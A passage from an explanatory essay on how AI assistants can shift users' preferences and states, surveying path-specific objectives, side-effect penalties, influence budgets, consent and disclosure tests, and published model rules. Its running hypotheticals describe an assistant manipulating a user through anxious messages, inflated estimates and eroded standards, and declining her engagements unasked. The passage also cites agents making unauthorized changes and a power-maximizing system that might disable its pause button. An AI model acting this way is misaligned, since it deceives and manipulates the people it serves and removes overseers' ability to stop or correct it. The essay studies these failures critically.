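If everything about the woman is treated as delicate, the assistant gets credit only for formatting, and she ends up an hour short. This may be the right result, since the assistant can tell her about the shortfall on Monday and she can decide what to do. If the designers declare her bedtime usable, along with the alertness that an earlier night brings, the earlier bedtime scores highest, with six hours, and she finishes on time. If they declare "sleep" usable without specifying more, the assistant is also allowed to cut her sleep, which scores highest, with seven hours.

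The designers decide which of a person's states the assistant may use to reach its goal, and the mathematics enforces that decision. Farquhar and colleagues call the decision ethically complicated, and their method does not help designers make it. The method also cannot distinguish a good use of a state from a bad one. Once a person's bedtime is usable, the assistant may move it by twenty minutes or by three hours, whichever better serves its objective. An insomnia app has to treat sleep as usable, because it works only by changing the patient's sleep.

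The line between what is delicate and what is usable can also fall within a person's opinion. Suppose the reward is the woman's rating of a report. An honest report gets a 6. A thinner one would get a 4 by her original standards, but it gets an 8 once the assistant has talked her into lower ones. If the developers treat her standards as delicate but her knowledge of what is in the report as usable, the thin report scores 4 and the assistant does the honest work. This requires the developers to be able to separate her standards from her knowledge and to have a good estimate of the 4.

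### The test on a simulated audience

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where regularly copying the most accurate recommenders had made users' interests drift further. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

The researchers changed only the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. They computed each recommender's accuracy on substitute users whose interests it could not have affected. With the fixed state, these users kept their initial interests. With the policy baseline, they had the interests that random recommendations would have given them. With the state baseline, each user type's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

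All three versions slowed the drift in interests, the policy baseline slightly more than the others, and none lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. The extra computation added less than 15% to training time. Moving recommenders between audiences, the remedy Krueger and colleagues tried, slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further.

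Interests still drifted under every version, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. The simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so their interests are not stable, and removing the incentive could only slow the drift. The experiment measured how far interests moved, not whether users were better off. Farquhar and colleagues say they treated users' preferences as delicate because they could not define a desirable outcome for them.

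### The midnight drafts

Sleep is not stable either, since many ordinary actions can disturb it. Suppose the assistant works on the references overnight and sends the woman drafts to approve at midnight, because quick answers let it complete two more hours of formatting by morning. She then loses three hours of useful work the next day because she slept less.

An ordinary optimizer counts both effects, finds a net loss of one hour and waits until morning. A path-specific objective that treats her sleep and alertness as delicate scores the midnight drafts as if she had slept as usual. They score a gain of two hours, so the assistant sends them. Because the method ignores all effects that pass through her sleep, harms as well as benefits, it can make an assistant more careless about her sleep than it would otherwise be.

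Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method allows side effects, and they describe one that would be especially hard to fix. The content that most interests someone, given his present outlook, may also radicalize him. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize him would still show it to him because he finds it interesting.

### What experiments cannot measure

Designers often cannot estimate the scores by running trials on users. Suppose that formatting the references gives the woman a free evening. She may spend it writing, which the designers want to count. The free evening may also cheer her up and make her write faster, which they don't want to count if her mood is delicate. To score the formatting, they need to know how much she would write with a free evening but in the mood she would have been in without one. A trial can't show them this, because any woman who gets the free evening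 also gets its effect on her mood.

Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that experiments cannot identify an effect of this kind when the same intermediate fact, here the free evening, lies on both a path that counts and one that does not. The problem does not arise for effects over a single step, or in simulations, where a developer can run the same simulated woman twice, record her mood in one run and insert it into the other. For real people, developers have to make further assumptions or approximate.

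An inaccurate estimate makes the assistant worse at predicting which task levers will help, but it doesn't bring the incentive back as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the assistant's actions. A mistake in the diagram is more dangerous. If the designers list anxiety as delicate but forget guilt, the assistant can gain hours by making her feel guilty. Carey and colleagues also warn that having no incentive to change one variable means little if another variable acts as its proxy. For example, an assistant that gains nothing from the woman's anxiety but gains from prompt replies may still send messages that make her anxious, because anxious people reply promptly.

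### Penalizing side effects

A penalty for side effects would count the woman's lost sleep against the system. One such penalty from reinforcement learning research, relative reachability, penalizes a system for making states of the world harder or impossible to reach, which encourages reversible actions. It would penalize a declined dinner, because the evening will not come back, but it might barely penalize a week of dread from which she recovers.

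Attainable utility preservation measures a change by its effect on what the system could still achieve. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. The designers choose several auxiliary objectives, and Q_i(s, a) is how well the system could pursue objective i after taking action a in situation s. With a₀ as the default action, the adjusted reward is

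R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s, a₀),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary objectives do not have to be the things people care about most. The idea is that an action with large effects on many objectives probably has a large effect on those things too.

Suppose there are two auxiliary objectives, keeping the woman rested and keeping her in touch with friends, and each scores 10 if the assistant does nothing. The anxious messages lower the rest score to 4, so the penalty is λ × 6/20. If λ is 10, the messages score 9 − 3 = 6, still more than formatting, which scores 5 and has no penalty. If λ is 20, they score 3, less than formatting. A large enough gain can therefore outweigh the penalty, whereas a path-specific objective gives the gain no value.

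The formula also penalizes improvements. A treatment that raised her rest score from 10 to 16 would incur the same penalty as the messages. Overman and Bayati explain that counting changes in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. But counting both also makes the method a poor fit for a system whose purpose is to help someone change. If the designers had left friendships off the list, declining all her engagements might not have been penalized.

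The original method gives designers no principled way to choose λ. Overman and Bayati adjust it as the system runs:

λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed after the latest action, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that the designers will accept and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, one full harm raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. They prove that, under certain conditions, the average harm settles at or below α in the long run. One of the conditions is that the default action is harmless.

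The rule works only if someone observes the harm. If nobody records the woman's dread, ℓ stays at 0 and the penalty keeps shrinking. An accepted rate of one in twenty may be fine for clumsy reminders, but not for anything that could lead a tired person to drive. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to rare catastrophes.

### Freezing a model of what the person wants

Another approach keeps the person as the judge but uses a model of her from before the system had any influence. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that earns its reward from the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of from real clicks. In the notation for changing rewards, where R_θ is the reward as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it, the system maximizes

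Σ R_θ̂(s, a, s′),

where θ̂ is an estimate of her initial state that stays fixed. Changing her opinions does not change the predicted clicks, so the system has no incentive to change them, but it still gains by showing her things she would have liked. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is a special case of their method, with her preferences as the delicate state and a fixed-state estimate.

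Carroll and colleagues' examples of Bob's recommender and Diana's trainer show when removing the incentive helps and when it doesn't. A recommender that uses Bob's initial scores never shows him conspiracy content, however far ahead it plans. But a trainer that uses a fixed model of Diana as she is when tired will never nudge her to exercise, so the method that protects Bob also keeps Diana inactive.

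A frozen model of the woman's preferences also goes out of date. If her manager tells her on Wednesday that a short report will do, she has a good reason to lower her standards, but the assistant keeps working towards the report she wanted on Monday. If the assistant's reward is the number of hours gained, freezing the model makes no difference, because the anxious messages gain nine hours whatever she thinks of them.

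The training data can also reintroduce the problem. A user may click on a third angry post only because the first two made her angry. A model trained on her full history would predict that click and so reward the recommender for showing her the sequence. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained by showing each user a single post. Either would remove much of this effect, but would also miss innocent connections between posts, such as those between two halves of a story.

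### Capping the total influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how much a system may change a person's preferences. Let θ_t be the person's preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. With d as a measure of distance, the influence at time t is

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

the distance between her expected preferences under the two policies. A policy is admissible only if Δ_t never exceeds a cap δ_max and the sum of all the Δ_t stays within a budget B.

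Suppose the woman's standards would stay at 8 out of 10 without the assistant, the cap is 1, the budget is 6, and measurements are weekly. If the assistant lowers her standards to 7 and they stay there, it uses up one unit of the budget every week, even if it does nothing further. After the sixth week, it will exceed the budget unless her standards recover. Lasting changes therefore use up more of the budget than passing ones, which seems right, since people have to live with them for longer.

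The cap works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any one time. The assistant may therefore lower her standards by one point overnight but not by two points over a year. Opposite changes can also cancel out, because the formula compares expected preferences. If a policy is equally likely to raise her standards to 10 or lower them to 6, the expected value is still 8 and the measured influence is zero, though her standards are certain to change by two points.

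The baseline matters as much as the caps. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings, but a human tutor in education. If a pupil comes to enjoy algebra, the change counts against the software's budget when the baseline is no teaching, but may not when the baseline is a good tutor. They also recognize that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction. A budget that stops an app from making someone a smoker would also limit how far it could help a smoker stop wanting to smoke.

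An optimizer that gains by lowering the woman's standards will lower them as far as the caps allow, so a budget limits the damage but does not remove the incentive. Kanwal and Tran present the idea as a sketch with no experiments, and do not specify the distance measure or the size of either cap.

### Language models

No one seems to have published a test of a path-specific objective or an influence budget on a language model that talks to users. Sahbane (2023) tested path-specific objectives against deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, but only in two simple games. Ordinary chatbot training resembles a frozen preference model in one respect, since developers often train a model to predict annotators' ratings and hold it fixed while the chatbot learns from it. But those ratings come from people other than the user, and if the fixed model rewards flattery,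 it will keep rewarding it.

The penalty approach has advanced further. Overman and Bayati replaced the Q_i with scores from a group of smaller language models and tested the penalty in text-based adventure games. It reduced a larger model's ethical violations, with little loss of game reward except under the strictest target. The people in those games are fictional, so the result shows that the penalty can restrain a language model's choices but not that it would protect a user's sleep or mood.

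*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses the same theory for a different purpose. It has an agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it as it goes. This may help the agent foresee harm, but it does not change the agent's objective, and the diagram shows which ways of changing the person would work as clearly as it shows their dangers.

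*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes the incentive. Training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval, which takes the longer term into account. The paper uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to prove that the agent has no control incentive over later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has one over all of them. The agent keeps its incentive over the present state and over the approval itself. It would have no reason to spend a week lowering the woman's standards for the sake of later ratings, but an anxious message that works within the hour could still earn it reward, as could flattery if she is also the overseer.

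Applying a path-specific objective to a chatbot would be difficult because one sentence can affect both the task and the person. "Your main claim still has no source" helps the woman fix her report and may also alarm her. To score that sentence, a developer would have to predict how much work it would save if she took in the information but felt as she would have without it.

Researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by measuring them in evaluations, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one in which 11 models carried out 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as sending new invitations to outside partners when asked only to move a meeting. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that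 achieved the user's goal. When the request was ambiguous, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask.

These figures depend on a strict definition of what the user authorized, and counting only changes visible outside the workspace halves them. They measure overstepping, not harm. Nothing in the tasks rewarded the agents for influencing anyone, so the figures are a useful warning against relying on incentives alone, because an assistant can overstep, for example by canceling the wrong dinner, even when it gains nothing.

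Instructions to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in the three models tested this way, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. An assistant that had to ask before each change to the woman's calendar would probably get less done by Friday, but she would know which dinners it proposed to decline.

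## Whose approval makes a change acceptable

An assistant that asks before it acts avoids many mistakes, but sometimes the answer depends on when it asks. As Carroll and colleagues first describe the case, Alice wants help eating healthily and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrules an adult's choice about what she eats. If it agrees, her first request was pointless, because she made it for exactly this situation.

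They adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. He wants that help now, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and wish the assistant had left him alone.

### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Because scores change with a person's cognitive state, a designer has to decide which state's scores to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Derek and for two people from earlier examples, Bob and Diana. A recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired.

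| Objective | What the system maximizes | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the sum of scores, each from the person at that step | show conspiracies | nudge | do nothing |
| Final reward | the sum of scores from the person at the end | show conspiracies | nudge | encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | the sum of scores from the person at the start | do nothing | do nothing | encourage poetry |
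| Natural-shift reward | the sum of scores from the person as they would have been at each step without the system | do nothing | do nothing | encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's cognitive states as they would have been | do nothing | do nothing | do nothing |
| Myopic reward | the present person's score for the next step only | do nothing | do nothing | encourage poetry |
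| Privileged reward | the sum of scores from one version that the designer picks | depends on the pick | depends on the pick | depends on the pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | benefits that leave no reachable version worse off than inaction would | do nothing | do nothing | do nothing |

Real-time reward protects Derek, because his unhappiness as a poet counts for as long as it lasts, but it doesn't protect Bob, whose later scores outweigh his original objection. A defender could reply that Bob should have objected more strongly, with a penalty that grew with the length of the influence. But the conspiracy theorist Bob becomes could then raise his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end. Adding up the scores makes sense only if both versions of Bob use the same units, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that.

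Final reward has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience afterwards. Standard chatbot training resembles it, since annotators compare replies after reading them. However, it lets the system influence which version of the person does the judging. Under final reward, a single step is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile, because he scores the exposure after it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. With Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to approve of the whole period.

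Maximizing initial reward prevents this, but it can trap people in their old preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a human player in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. She starts out caring only about delivering plates. A robot that maximizes her initial scores would stop her from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would help them win, because she might start to like onions. Maximizing initial reward doesn't always prevent influence either. In Derek's case, it turns him into a poet and keeps him one, although his own later scores for this are −10 a step.

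Natural-shift reward lets the standard change only in the ways the person would have changed without the AI. Diana would have stayed tired without the trainer, so the trainer leaves her on the couch. The constrained objective is stricter and forbids any effect on the person's cognitive states, which would stop a tutor from teaching. Myopic reward rules out slow schemes, but it still allows the step that makes the ambitious Derek unhappy, because he approves of it.

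Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person. Yudkowsky once proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anybody can reach such a state, which would leave no one to consult. Franklin and colleagues object to the usual picture of the ideal judge as calm and unhurried, because some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a designer who chooses the calm version has already rejected that view.

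### Giving every version a veto

Unambiguous desirability, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids choosing a version. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that a person in cognitive state θ would expect from policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version without making it worse for another. Each version compares only its own scores, so the different versions don't need to share units.

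The rule does allow some influence. Taylor cannot decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the rule allows the AI to persuade Taylor towards either career.

In most cases, the different versions of a person disagree. The natural Bob vetoes conspiracy content, and the tired Diana vetoes the nudge. If Derek becomes a poet, his unhappy version would rather the assistant had done nothing. Inaction always satisfies the inequality, which only requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction, and when the versions disagree it may be the only policy that does. Kanwal and Tran conclude that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Their claim that inaction always satisfies the whole criterion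 is too strong, because it fails the second part in Taylor's case.

The problem is worse because a version of a person counts as "reachable" if some policy could produce it, including a manipulative one. Suppose an assistant is persuasive enough to convince the woman with the report that using software to format references is cheating. That version of her can then veto the formatting, even if the assistant never mentions the subject. A system that is better at changing people can reach more versions of them who might object, so it may do less for them.

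The rule can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. By his initial preferences, the outcome improves from −1 to 0, but once frightened, he scores the same outcome at −5. Frightening him still satisfies unambiguous desirability, because he prefers two units to one whether he is calm or frightened. Fear lowers his score by the same amount however much he drinks, so it doesn't affect that comparison. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

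The messages that make the woman anxious can pass in the same way. She wants her report finished whether she is calm or anxious. If her scores in both states cover only the report and her evenings, and in both she would give up the evenings for the report, she has no reason in either state to veto the messages. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly represent a preference about moving from one cognitive state to another. The woman may care a great deal about being made anxious, so a test has to let her object to the method as well as the result.

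### Testing the method

Franklin and colleagues distinguish what people want their preferences to be from how they want those preferences to form. A man may want to enjoy exercise and still refuse to let anyone hypnotize him into enjoying it. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that influence a person isn't aware of interferes with her autonomy, because she can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. On this view, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, while induced addiction is not. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

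Consent in advance can resolve some conflicts between versions of a person. Diana could tell her trainer on an energetic morning to nudge her that evening, whatever she says then. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) describe software that someone installs before going out drinking, which blocks messages until the user solves simple maths problems, and a system that an older person chooses to disconnect scam calls. They consider such restrictions permissible because people set them up themselves to prevent specific behaviour they can foresee, and because the restrictions are limited in duration and extent. Alice's request meets these conditions except that it has no end date. If she had asked for a month of refusals, the assistant would have good grounds to hold her to it.

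A disclosure test is simpler to apply: an assistant may influence a person only in ways it would be willing to tell them about, including its reasons. Company rules also contain this idea. Dimming the lights can pass, since it would probably still make the woman sleepy if she knew about it. Sending someone a message to make them anxious so that they work longer would fail the test in most conversations.

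Philosophers disagree about whether secrecy is what makes manipulation wrong. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the influencer thinks should govern them. By Noggle's definition, an assistant that deliberately makes the woman more afraid than the deadline warrants is manipulating her, even if it does so openly. This definition is hard to apply to an assistant because it is unclear what ideals an assistant holds, so its developers would have to supply a standard of reasonable fear.

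Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change (2024) concerns a person's ability to determine their own values. An argument the person can examine and reject leaves that ability intact, but exhaustion or isolation may weaken it even if no one tells them anything false.

London and Heidari also set conditions for helping someone against her apparent wishes. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform when one absent-mindedly boards a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls him off. This is justified if the helper knows what the friend would choose on reflection, the friend lacks a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the intervention burdens him less than the mistake would. The woman's assistant fails the third condition whenever it acts without asking, because it could tell her about the shortfall.

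The table applies these tests to two levers from the report example, each used in two ways. The last column covers the case where the woman said on Monday, "Frighten me if I slow down."

| Test | Secretly dims the lights | Agrees an earlier bedtime with her | Sends anxious messages unasked | Sends them at her request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences about being changed | probably fails | passes | fails | passes |
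| Consent in advance | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| Willingness to disclose | can pass | passes | fails | passes |
| No hidden influence | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| No unwarranted beliefs or emotions | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Ability to determine her own values | passes | passes | doubtful | doubtful |
| London and Heidari's conditions | fails | passes | fails | passes within limits |

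The tests disagree about the lights because sleepiness is neither a false belief nor an unreasonable emotion, and an assistant might be willing to explain the lights if she asked. That willingness seems a poor excuse for not telling her. Explaining takes one sentence, so a disclosure test should require an assistant to explain without being asked.

The messages the woman requested are harder to judge. She knows the method and chose it, which removes most of what was wrong with it. But inflated fear could affect decisions she never meant to hand over, such as whether to visit a sick relative. Her request is a reason to permit accurate, pointed reminders for a few days, with an easy way to stop them, but it doesn't justify inventing threats.

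London and Heidari add two conditions that apply to any interaction. It must leave a person able to live above a minimum level in each basic area of life, such as health, emotions and relationships. And if it rules out one of the best lives open to her, judged by her own considered values, it must leave her another at least as good. An earlier bedtime that she can ignore rules out none of these lives, but a week of dread may rule out the week she would most have valued. However, London and Heidari treat her values as fixed, so their conditions are hard to apply when the assistant changes those values by talking her into wanting a thinner report.

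### Approval that the influence produced

Suppose the woman is delighted with her thinner report on Friday. One of Kanwal and Tran's proposed constraints is "reflective endorsement", which requires that a person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by her preferences at the end of the period. Her delight satisfies this constraint, but the assistant has shaped the preferences she judges by. Final reward has the same weakness. Collecting fresh feedback may not help either. Carroll and colleagues note that once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may repeat that he wants to stay one.

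Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, "epistemic integrity", rules out some of these cases. It requires that the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not, on average, become less accurate. An assistant that persuaded the woman by falsely claiming that nobody reads the references would violate it. If the claim was true, she may have good reason to lower her standards. But the constraint covers only factual errors, so it would not rule out wearing her down without telling her anything false.

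Some approval of this kind should count. A pupil may approve of her algebra lessons because they led her to love algebra, and few people would tell her teacher to disregard that. A better check is to tell the person how the change came about and then ask whether they still approve. The pupil can hear a full account of her lessons and still be glad of them. The woman might feel differently about her report if she learned that the assistant had spent the week lowering her standards because that was easier than improving the work. Where the influence wears off, as it does for Bob after a step without conspiracy content, developers can also pause the system before they ask.

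### People who have adapted to bad conditions

A person's preferences can be suspect before any AI is involved. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster contrasts this kind of adjustment, which people don't notice in themselves, with deliberately shaping one's own character. Amartya Sen argued that people living with lasting deprivation often learn to want little, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum drew similar conclusions from the lives of poor women in India, and proposed a list of basic capabilities to which everyone has a claim, whatever they have learned to expect.

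Suppose a woman has slept five hours a night for years because her job leaves no time for more. She says she is fine and asks her assistant to help her fit more work into the evening. She consents, and the assistant hides nothing and creates no false beliefs. Its help may hardly change her sleep compared with what would have happened anyway.

London and Heidari's minimum levels are useful here because they don't depend on what the person wants. London and Heidari distinguish someone who falls below the minimum but could avoid it from someone who has no alternative. A woman who loves her work and could cut her hours is entitled to keep them. If she can't cut them, London and Heidari regard her situation as a wrong to put right, but the assistant still isn't entitled to send her to bed. It can tell her how sleeping five hours a night affects people and help her ask for different hours.

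The danger is that a system could dismiss anyone's contentment as mere adaptation to limited options. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own appraisal of them should decide which. Someone who takes up chess after an injury ends her running career may love it only because she can no longer run, but that love is no less worth having. Her appraisal may itself have adapted, so a minimum standard is still useful. But the standard should cover only a few basic things, and when someone falls below it, an assistant should offer alternatives before doing anything else.

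### Levers that work only in secret

Some ways of influencing a person stop working once the person knows about them. If the assistant tells the woman that her remaining sections will take twelve hours when it expects nine, she may start earlier and finish on time. If she knew that it inflated its estimates by a third, she would correct for it.

She could agree to the method without knowing when the assistant uses it, much as patients in a blinded trial agree not to know which treatment they are getting. For example, she might let it inflate some of its estimates this week and tell her on Saturday which ones. This is far better than inflating them secretly, though she may then discount every estimate. An inflated estimate could also mislead her in other decisions, such as whether to cancel a dinner or ask her manager for an extension. London and Heidari count misrepresenting what someone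 is able to do as a form of deception.

An assistant should not use a secret method of changing a person if she could not agree to any version of it in advance. This rule would sometimes prevent a real benefit, but secrecy removes her chance to report that the method is harming her. That loss is large when the assistant may have misjudged what she wants.

### Keeping the person's options open

All these tests require some knowledge of what a person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid this requirement. Their system is designed to increase the range of goals a person could achieve and does not estimate which goals she actually has, so it would not have to choose between the Alice who wants vegetables and the Alice who wants a burger.

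For each possible goal g, the system estimates V(g), the probability that she would achieve it if she pursued it, allowing for her mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. Her power, measured in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum covers all her possible goals. Setting ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliable outcomes, and Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is zero.

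Suppose the woman's week can end in four ways, with or without a finished report and with or without dinner with friends. On her own she cannot finish the report, so she can choose only whether to have the dinner, which gives her one bit of power. If the assistant formats her references and offers an earlier bedtime, she can bring about any of the four outcomes and has two bits. If it declines the dinner for her, she is back to one. If its anxious messages keep her at her desk whatever she wants, only one outcome is left and she has zero bits, so the best option under the original reward ranks last on this measure.

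Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated human from the square she wanted to reach. The robot did not know her goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of her way. This is a neat demonstration that a robot can help someone without guessing her goal, but the test involved only one person and one door, and it left out nearly everything that makes the woman's week complicated.

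In their mathematical analysis, the system would also avoid offering too many choices, because people make more mistakes with a long menu. In a simple case, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the action that serves her goal. With β and ζ both at 2, that is about six. The system would also ask for confirmation before obeying some commands. In one version of the model, with a human error rate of 10%, it asks twice and then obeys.

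Alice's request to bind herself is harder for this approach to handle. Suppose that when fast food is available, she always gets it when she wants it, but eats well only half the time when she means to. The sum is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. If the assistant blocks fast food, she is certain to eat well but has no other option, which is zero bits. Counted this way, the restriction she asked for makes her worse off. The system might still obey after asking for confirmation, since being able to restrict oneself is also an option. But many worthwhile choices, such as marrying or keeping a promise, matter partly because they close off alternatives.

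The measure also counts options without weighting them by importance. London and Heidari warn that new options can be trivial, like being able to start music on a smart speaker without finding one's phone, and they restrict meaningful benefit to basic capabilities and a person's own life plans. Heitzig and Potham reply that a list of basic capabilities is difficult to compile, and that a system would need to understand a great deal about human life to use one. Both approaches have a real weakness. Being easy to compute does not make a count safer if it treats a friendship and a choice of fonts as equal.

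The objective also does not remove the incentive to change the person. People who make fewer mistakes can achieve more goals, so the system gains by putting them in states where they decide better. It would have a reason to get the woman to bed early whether or not she had asked, and perhaps to keep her away from wine.

Heitzig and Potham themselves list further problems. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them all to reach their goals. It might let someone have less power now in exchange for more later. If it estimated that it was very helpful, it might even disable its pause button, since pausing it would leave the person able to achieve less. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to count all such effects as undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power. The pause button gives the clearest reason to count them as undesirable,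 because a person who cannot stop the system has lost the power to correct its estimate of how helpful it is.

The count also misses changes to what a person wants. If the assistant talks the woman out of caring about a thorough report, she could still write one, so her measured power stays the same and the system is neither rewarded nor penalised for lowering her standards. Kanwal and Tran, who favour preserving options when a system is unsure of a person's preferences, argue that it must also protect that person's ability to revise their beliefs and values. That requirement would cover the thinner report, but a developer would have to measure how open the woman's mind still is, and Kanwal and Tran offer no way to do so.

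## Written rules for assistants and agents

Developers have to train assistants before anyone has settled whose approval counts, so some write and publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. OpenAI last revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026.

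### Manipulation, dependence and well-being

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude should consider the goal behind a request as well as its literal content, along with the person's unstated standards, right to decide matters within their own life, and long-term well-being. In one example, a user says that his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, and Claude might notice his stress and consider whether to address it. The woman with the report is in much the same position, but her assistant deliberately makes her stress worse.

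Claude may not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or getting around their reasoning. It may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Under Askell and Carlsmith's version of the disclosure test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone. They also hold Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow, one that rules out even white lies. The assistant therefore couldn't tell the woman that nine hours of work will take twelve, even if the lie would help her finish.

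Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and similarly the woman can let her assistant format references for years without either of them doing anything wrong. If she had said she wanted to improve her own formatting, the same help would be harder to justify. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. Askell and Carlsmith list flattery, manipulation and isolating people as corrosive, which counts heavily against the assistant declining all the woman's dinner invitations.

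OpenAI has organized its new Model Spec around five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Its models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) also set "red lines" that apply wherever its models run, including a commitment not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. OpenAI has also committed to optimizing replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

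A new passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, covers what a user would want if she thought about it longer. The model can point out that she may regret sending an angry email and help her think it over, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision she has already made. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that the woman will one day be glad she skipped Thursday's dinner, it is not allowed to make that decision for her.

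The new Spec also applies to the thinner report. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It can argue for one side if the user asks, but it shouldn't assume she wants this based on what it thinks she would like to hear. If she asks whether a short report would do, the model should give her an honest assessment, including what her readers would lose.

Less is public about how Microsoft's draft code would work in practice. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model that can finish a task only by working around the rules has to let the task fail. In the case of the report, the model would have to tell the woman on Monday that she is an hour short. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised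 version to guide its models from 2027.

### Acting beyond the request

OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It also tells models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, which is usually part of declining a dinner invitation.

The new version has more guidance on controlling side effects and telling the user about them, but OpenAI has lowered the rule's rank. The Spec sorts instructions into five levels:

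- root: rules that nobody can override in a conversation
- system: rules that only OpenAI can change
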